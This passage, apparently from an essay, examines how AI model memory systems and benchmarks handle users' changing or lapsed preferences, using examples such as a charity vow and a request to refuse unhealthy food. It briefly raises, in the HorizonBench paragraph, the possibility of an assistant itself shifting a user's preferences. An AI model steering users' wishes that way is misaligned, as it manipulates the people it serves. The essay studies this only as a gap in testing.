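None of this helps when nothing prompts the system to reconsider. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls this problem "trigger blindness" and says it arises because most memory systems revise an entry only when new information comes in. If a user stops wanting to be a doctor and has no reason to mention it, the assistant receives no such information. Occasionally asking the user about old entries could catch such cases, particularly before an expensive decision.

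### What the tests don't measure

Benchmarks of this kind usually treat the newer preference as the right one to follow. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tells graders that the older preference is "outdated and may be misleading" and that an answer is correct only if it uses the newer one. This works for someone who used to like jazz and now likes folk, but not for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse if she ever requested unhealthy food. Her request for fast food is newer, so a grader following these instructions would mark the assistant down for refusing, even though she had asked it to.

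To cover such cases, a benchmark would need to include old wishes that the user had asked others to honour even after a change of mind, wishes that had simply lapsed, and cases where the best response is to ask. *PairPref* (2026) takes a step in this direction by testing whether a model applies a preference in one situation and sets it aside in another, though the preference remains valid in both. This separates preferences that don't apply in a given situation from those the user no longer holds, but it doesn't identify which abandoned preferences the user still wanted followed.

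We also learn little from these tests about desires that fade without being replaced. In *HorizonBench*, every changed preference takes a new value, so no case resembles that of Gary, who lost interest in Japan and wanted nothing in its place. And because the researchers write the conversation histories in advance, the model under test can't have influenced the user's preferences. A high score therefore doesn't show that an assistant can recognise a change it caused.

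If a system keeps only a user's latest preference, it can't settle the hardest cases later. Suppose the woman who vowed at twenty to give a tenth of her income to famine relief tells her assistant at fifty to cancel the payments. If the assistant has overwritten the vow, it can't remind her that she once asked to be held to it, or ask whether this is the change she feared. It could do both if it had asked her at twenty whether the vow should stand even if she changed her mind, and had stored her answer. A ChatGPT user can already write something similar as a custom instruction, which OpenAI describes as direct guidance on how the assistant should respond. But the user can delete the instruction at any time, including when they are in the mood it was meant to guard against.
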